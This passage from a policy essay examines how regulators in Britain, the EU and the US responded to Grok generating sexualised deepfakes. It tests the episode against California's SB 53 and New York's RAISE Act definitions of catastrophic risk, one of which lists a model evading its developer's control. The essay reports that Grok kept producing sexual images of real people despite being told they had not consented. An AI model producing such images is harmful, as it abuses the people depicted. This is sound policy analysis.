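xAI and X made some changes under pressure, without a ruling. After Ofcom intervened, xAI restricted standalone Grok in January so that people could not use it to make images of real people in revealing clothes. The company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, later stopped users in Britain from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok. X also closed a loophole that had let accounts without age checks see pornography.

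The restrictions on sexual images of real people did not fully work. According to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

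The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content and gender-based violence from Grok, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's features. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists these allegations. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches, such as misleading verification badges.

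The case was still undecided in early December 2026, when the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle reviewed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If she is right, X ignored a duty of prevention.

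Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, much faster than any European sanction, but the blocks also cut off people who used it lawfully. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato went to the High Court in July. According to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026), she wants an order that would make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. If she wins, a victim will have used an ordinary lawsuit to obtain the sort of preventive measure that regulators were still considering.

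### What American states count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

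The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

1. gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
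2. carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

This is a much lower bar than existential risk, since a billion-dollar theft might kill nobody.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, including its concept of catastrophic risk. The original version covered a wider range of crimes by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention.

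### Grok under these definitions

The table applies California's definition to what happened in December 2025 and January 2026:

| Element | Grok episode |
|---|---|
| A frontier model is involved | Probably yes: outside estimates put xAI's largest language models above 10^26 calculations, though the separate image generator may be smaller |
| The developer's model contributes materially | Yes, since Grok made the pictures |
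| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No known deaths; doubtful for injuries |
| Or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
| A single incident | Doubtful, because many users made separate requests |
| One of the three kinds of conduct | No |

A lawyer could argue that the injury element covers severe psychiatric illness, because SB 53 refers to "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk but to "bodily injury" in parts of its definition of a safety incident. With so many victims, it would not be absurd to expect more than 50 such cases, though nobody has documented them.

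The money threshold is harder to reach because lost earnings are not damage to property. Even if a million women each lost $1,000 in earnings because of the pictures, the $1 billion total would not count. New York's original phrase, "rights in money or property", might have been slightly more favourable to them.

Even a much deadlier episode would not meet the laws' conduct requirements. Suppose that 60 women had killed themselves because of the pictures, and that a court treated the episode as a single incident. The death toll would exceed 50, but Grok would not have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control. It also would not have committed a listed crime by itself, because people asked for the pictures. New York's original text probably would not have covered the episode either, because a user's request for each picture looks like meaningful human intervention. Under that text,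 though, a lawyer could at least have pointed out that the state's penal law covers spreading sexual deepfakes and that Grok posted them automatically.

Extortion is the item on California's list closest to Harris's example. An AI agent that found women's photographs, made fake nudes and blackmailed the women without human supervision would satisfy the conduct element, though more than 50 of its victims would still have to die or be seriously injured. A man who uses AI to blackmail his partner does not satisfy that element, however badly he harms her, and lowering the number of casualties required would not change this. Legislators elsewhere, including those behind Illinois's frontier bill, SB 315, would have to add sexual abuse by human users to the definition if they wanted it to cover Grok.

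California's legislature passed separate laws on catastrophic AI risk and deepfake abuse in 2025. In October, two weeks after signing SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, Governor Newsom signed AB 621, which lets victims sue companies that knowingly help others distribute deepfake pornography.

### What persuaded legislators

The Take It Down Act grew out of campaigns against "revenge porn", and it covers real images as well as fakes. Its best-known advocates were teenagers, among them Elliston Berry of Texas, who was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her from ordinary photos. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. Melania Trump backed it strongly, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its supporters talked about girls targeted at school and images that platforms would not remove, and did not need to claim that humanity was in danger.

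Much of the opposition was about free speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse, supported criminal penalties but feared that people would misuse the removal requirement to get lawful content taken down. Calling fake nudes an existential risk would not have answered this objection.

In Britain, Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, led the parliamentary campaign for an offence of creating sexual deepfakes. Women's groups and the law professor Clare McGlynn supported it. McGlynn was lead author on the interview study that had used the phrase "existential threat" for individual victims. Even so, the main argument for the offence was that making such an image without consent is itself a violation. That is a stronger basis for an offence than a claim about ruined lives, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove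 how badly the victim suffered.

European politicians talked about sexual violence. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), Michael McNamara, a member who helped lead the negotiations, said that nudification apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called non-consensual deepfake nudes a form of gender-based violence. Some legislators also had personal reasons to care. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a study by the think tank Agora Digital Transformation linked 50 members of the European Parliament to deepfake pornography.

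Groups worried about extinction campaigned for deepfake laws, ControlAI with draft bills and the Future of Life Institute through a coalition. The link is even clearer for Encode, a youth-led American group that co-sponsored SB 53 and also backed the Take It Down Act. But their support does not show that they changed the outcome. The Future of Life Institute's coalition had wanted AI developers to be liable, but the Take It Down Act binds only people who publish images and platforms that host them. The groups therefore seem to have had little influence on that law, or at least not enough to win what they most wanted.

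The EU ban is much closer to their proposals, but the Grok scandal is enough to explain it. Members of the European Parliament announced in mid-January 2026 that they would seek a ban, and two committees approved their position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to solve the problem. He decided to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". He was arguing for prevention, but he did not base his argument on the risk of catastrophe.

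Years of warnings about AI may still have made legislators more willing to regulate it, though that would be hard to test. If true, it would suggest that talk of extinction helped victims of deepfake abuse a little, but it would not show that the abuse had to be called an existential risk.

### Before the harm or after it

Laws against present harms may have done better because they fitted ordinary law. Legislators already knew how to criminalize sharing private images, and they could add fakes to the crime. The Take It Down Act took about eleven months from introduction to signature and won almost unanimous support. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed only after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans, and it does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

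Whether laws on present harms advanced faster than laws on catastrophic risk depends on when one starts counting. Sexual deepfakes became a public problem in late 2017, more than seven years before Trump signed the federal law. SB 53 came 28 months after the extinction statement of May 2023 and 23 years after Bostrom's 2002 paper. The speed of legislation is therefore poor evidence for either side, but the breadth of support for the deepfake laws is good evidence that they did not need to be linked to extinction to seem urgent.

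The other reading is that laws on deepfake abuse mostly act after the harm, while legislators required prevention only for catastrophic risks. This fits the United States well. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes or threaten to, and it makes platforms remove images that victims report. Neither part requires AI developers to test whether a model will generate a fake nude image of a real woman on request. SB 53 makes developers plan ahead, but only for catastrophic harms, which don't include deepfake abuse. Criminal penalties may also prevent some abuse through deterrence, but they have less effect on anonymous users and people in other countries.

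This reading was not quite right about Europe, where the Online Safety Act and the DSA both already required X to assess risks in advance. Neither law depends on deaths or a catastrophe. But these duties did little for victims. They apply to platforms, and the British ones did not cover standalone Grok. X apparently left Grok out of its European reports, and nearly a year after the scandal neither regulator had punished X.

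The EU ban weakens the second reading further. It puts the duty on suppliers of AI systems, including systems with many lawful uses, and it applies before anyone becomes a victim. It covers even a small image generator if the generator lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also shows that legislators can require suppliers to prevent harm to one person, without a threshold of 50 deaths or 10^26 training calculations.

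Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the best answer. She writes that Grok did not lack safeguards by accident, and that vigorous enforcement of the DSA might have achieved more. Virkkunen at first took a similar view, telling members of the Parliament that existing laws already did much to address the problem, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. But McNamara told Euronews (2026) that the law had a gap.

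McNamara has the better argument about tools outside large platforms. The DSA's risk duties could apply to X, but a small nudification website has no comparable duty to report its risks to the Commission. Vergnolle's point is stronger for Grok, because a regulator that takes more than ten months to apply one law may be no quicker with another. The EU's AI Office also shares responsibility for the new ban with national authorities, some of which may not yet have the legal powers they need.

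The Commission did at least use the two laws together. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping nudification apps from spreading. That could reduce casual abuse quickly, since an app loses most of its customers if people cannot find it in a store. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make nudified images harder to create and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. Britain's approach may become similar. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

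The regulation that created the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. These duties are meant to prevent other present harms, such as discrimination and errors in hiring, credit and policing, and the first will now apply only from December 2027. A European in Robert Williams's position will therefore have to wait at least a year longer than a victim of deepfake abuse for preventive rules.
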